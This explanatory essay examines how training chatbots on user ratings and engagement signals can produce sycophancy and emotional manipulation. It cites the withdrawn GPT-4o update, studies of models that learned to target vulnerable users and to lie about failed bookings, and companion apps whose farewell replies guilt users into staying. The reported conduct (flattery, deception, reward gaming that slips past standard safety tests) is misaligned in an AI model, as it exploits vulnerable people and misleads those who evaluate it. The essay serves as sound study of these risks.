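Learning from ratings can turn a mild preference among users into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose a user describes a fight with her sister and the chatbot can give either of two answers. Answer A tells her she was right, and answer B suggests that her sister may have had a point. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns scores r_A and r_B such that

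P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6.

Solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The size of the penalty is set by a number called β. If training fully reaches its goal, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

(its earlier probability) × exp(reward / β).

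Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.405 / β). With β = 0.1, that is exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that gave each answer half the time before training would validate the user about 98% of the time afterward, even though 40% of raters preferred the other answer.

The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the model would validate 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, even a 52% preference for validation would raise the model's rate from 50% to 69%. Companies rarely publish their settings and often stop training before it reaches this limit, so the 98% figure is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate of any real chatbot's behavior.

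Users plausibly prefer chatbots that validate them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in the journal Science in which chatbots were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when they gave bad advice. Flattering advice also made people less likely to apologize and more convinced they were right.

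### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

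The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores the candid answer 0.3 higher than the validating one. Under the formula, with β = 0.1, a model that started from an even split would validate the user only 5% of the time. If the company adds a second reward that scores validation 0.405 higher, the total favours validation by 0.105, and the model would validate the user 74% of the time.

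OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had given a simpler explanation, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

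How OpenAI chose between versions also played a part. Some expert testers had found that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. At the time, its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy or use the company's research on emotional reliance.

Cox reports that lawsuits allege GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several users' suicides. These allegations concern the model's behaviour and don't establish that ratings of intimate chats caused it.

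### Flattering only the users who reward it

An experiment suggests that most users' good judgement may not outweigh the influence of the few who reward harmful replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs. Some of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

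Even when only 2% of the users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happens because a model can learn a different reply for each kind of conversation. In the earlier formula, the odds change separately for each prompt, so the 98% who reward good advice don't protect the other 2% if the model can tell the two groups apart.

Intimate content could make it much easier for a chatbot to predict whether flattery will earn a thumbs-up. The simulated users' backgrounds contained hints, for example that someone was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real people give similar hints when they write that they have nobody else to talk to. A chat about a spreadsheet rarely contains anything as useful for this prediction.

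The researchers first tried adding safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, though the model scored better on standard safety tests. The researchers also tried having another model filter out harmful replies before training, which worked better in some settings but backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

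The therapy users were simulated and the researchers chose what was rewarded, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots. Real ratings show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude repeatedly wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users who had sent messages like these later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

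The most common kind of severe case, which could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average.

This is a problem for the feedback exception to opt-outs. A company that trains on every rated chat would collect the user's approval while they feel relieved, and might never learn about the regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. People who rate chats may differ from those who don't, and some may want to be told what to do.

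### When rewarding affection makes a chatbot say goodbye

Rewards based on users' reactions don't always make chatbots clingy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta AI would get a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often in conversations the researchers call "AI bonding". People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

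The researchers trained three models that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from 0.1% to about 0.128% of messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies also became more cheerful.

But the models also became more likely to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and both models trained to get hearts from users asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart when they are about to leave, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. In one conversation, the chatbot kept saying goodbye while the user was still typing.

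That chatbot was annoying in a different way from a clingy one. Much of what the heart measured was timing, even though its name suggests affection, so a company can't predict what a reward will teach from its name alone.

### Rewarding people for staying

Rewarding continued use aims more directly at keeping people in the conversation. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on Chai's conversations to predict whether a user would keep chatting and wouldn't ask for a different reply. For each message, the chatbot usually wrote four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's parameters didn't change. After 30 days, 30.3% more of the new users were still active than in a comparison group without the reward model.

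The researchers also tested the two parts of the reward separately. A reward that predicted only whether users would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised the number of users still active after 30 days by 12.1%. A reward that predicted only whether users would accept the reply made conversations 3.6% longer but raised that number by 24.7%. Giving people replies they were happy with was therefore a more effective way to bring them back than keeping them in a conversation.

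Each tenfold increase in the number of conversations used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. This gives companion apps a strong commercial reason to train on as many conversations as they can. Chai also published its dataset of 50 million partial conversations after anonymizing them.

Meta's more recent project used larger models and combined several of the routes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and their choices provided the main reward. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help select example replies for training. It then compared versions in week-long tests with real users.

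Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how many days people chatted and 19.4% in how much they chatted if they chatted at all. Nie and colleagues track tone, refusals and instruction-following in detail, but they don't report whether users became dependent on the characters.

An average can hide a large change in how often a few people chat. Suppose people chat with a character on three days a week, and a new version leaves 98% of them unaffected but makes the other 2% come back every day. The average rises from 3 days to 3.08, a gain of 2.7%. Meta credited its image features with gains of around 2% on its measure of how often people chatted, and treated the features as successes. A company that looks only at the average couldn't tell whether a feature appealed slightly more to everyone or led a few people to use it compulsively.

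Optimizing too hard for the reward can also reduce engagement. One version of Meta's chatbot scored unusually well with the reward model trained on user traffic, but people chatted 2.9% less, and the chatbot used far more emojis. Meta now treats very high reward scores as a warning sign, which protects engagement but not necessarily users.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of attachment-seeking behaviour in real products comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had a model exchange four messages with each character on six companion apps and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

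| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the character would suffer. Some described physically holding the user back. The apps produced all of these replies after a very short conversation, so a long relationship with the user wasn't necessary.

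Such replies keep people chatting, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, a chatbot answered their goodbye with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the polite farewell and 3.6 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The other manipulative messages had smaller effects. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the increase. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app.

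Rewarding a chatbot for engagement over the next ten minutes could therefore encourage these messages, while rewarding it for keeping the user until next month might discourage them. But De Freitas and colleagues don't know how the companies trained their models. The clingy replies could have come from engagement rewards, from fiction in the pre-training data, or from instructions to play a devoted girlfriend. Chai had openly trained a reward model for engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used manipulation, which is a reason not to assume that engagement rewards were the cause. Flourish, which used no manipulation, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so its different purpose may matter more than its training data.

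### Do people become more attached?

A chatbot can write clingy messages without making anyone depend on it, so it helps to measure its effect on users too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that made one model more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. Interest in having an AI companion in future was 5.8 percentage points higher among people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions. Interest peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so a subtle chatbot may be more effective than an overt one.

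The effect on behaviour was less clear. The researchers also recorded whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, as a possible sign of attachment. On average, the relationship-seeking versions made no significant difference, partly because people often said goodbye to the coldest version too.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a longer randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though lonely people may also use chatbots more. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

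That last result is a reason to doubt that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence by itself. But the trial varied how people used an existing chatbot and didn't train a new one on their messages, so it doesn't show what happens when a company trains on such messages.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trained matched models with and without intimate chats. Most changed the reward or the style of the replies and kept the conversations the same. Nie and colleagues at Meta came closest to testing the effect of the conversations themselves. They trained two models from the same starting point, one using prompts from recent chats and the other using prompts from chats with older versions. The first model increased chatting among people who used the characters by 10.6% compared with the second. This shows that the choice of user chats can affect engagement, but the test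 compared new chats with old ones, and both sets probably included intimate conversations.

A company could settle the question by training four models from the same starting point. Two would train on a mix of chats that includes intimate ones, and two on an equally large mix without them. Within each pair, one model would be rewarded for users' approval and the other for meeting guidelines written by clinicians. If both models rewarded for approval became clingy, the reward would be the main cause. If only the one trained on intimate chats did, the content of the chats would matter too.

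The company could easily make the first measurement by saying goodbye to each model and counting the manipulative replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. About 700 goodbyes per model would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%. Finding out whether people became dependent would take longer and require volunteers and a plan for helping anyone who did.

Until someone runs this experiment, the most plausible guess is that intimate chats amplify whatever the company rewards. These chats contain the clues that let the model tested by Williams and colleagues single out vulnerable users, and Meta's heart reward had its largest effect in emotional conversations. Training that rewards good judgement could use the same clues, because a model that can recognize a lonely user can also learn to ask whether there is a friend they could call.

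### Using the same chats to discourage reliance

Rewards can also discourage chatbots from seeking attachment. In OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, contractors mark ChatGPT down for flattery and for pretending to be human. Meta's annotators also read conversations with real users, but Meta asked them which reply was more engaging. The two companies use similar data and workers, but their different instructions lead them to reward different behavior.

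By the earlier calculation, if 60% of raters prefer the reply that doesn't flatter the user, training with β = 0.1 can also turn an even split into 98% candid replies. Such a large shift is a reason for caution, because a model could learn to be candid with someone who has just lost a child and needs comfort first. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist disagreeing with a patient. It is not yet known whether this would preserve both qualities.

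Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well Project Lily's ratings work. The company's 2025 work with clinicians is better documented. It found where a model fails people in distress, and finding such failures is probably the best reason to look at intimate chats.

### What excluding intimate chats would cost

If companies did not use intimate chats at all, chatbots would probably become somewhat worse at handling distress. They could still learn a lot from public writing about grief or addiction and from example answers by clinicians. But they would be more likely to miss indirect signs of danger, which experts find hard to invent. None of the studies here measures how much worse the chatbots would become.

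The greater danger is that a company would fail to notice harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the model had learned to exploit vulnerable users, because the behaviour appeared only in conversations with those users. If they make up 2% of users and chat as often as everyone else, a random sample of 2,400 conversations would contain only about 48 of theirs. A company would therefore need to look for these conversations deliberately. If it deleted them all, it could release a manipulative model that still scored very well on standard tests.

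But a company can test a model on a conversation without training on it. With users' permission, it could use a few thousand intimate chats to check whether a new version flatters people in distress or pressures them to keep talking.

Users' ratings of intimate chats are much easier to give up. They reward replies that felt good at the time, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that they can weaken the rewards that keep a model honest. A company could ignore a thumbs-up whenever a conversation involves a crisis, a relationship or signs of dependence, and have trained raters judge a small number of those replies instead. When choosing which version to release, it should likewise check whether any increase in use comes from a small group of people who now find it harder to stop.
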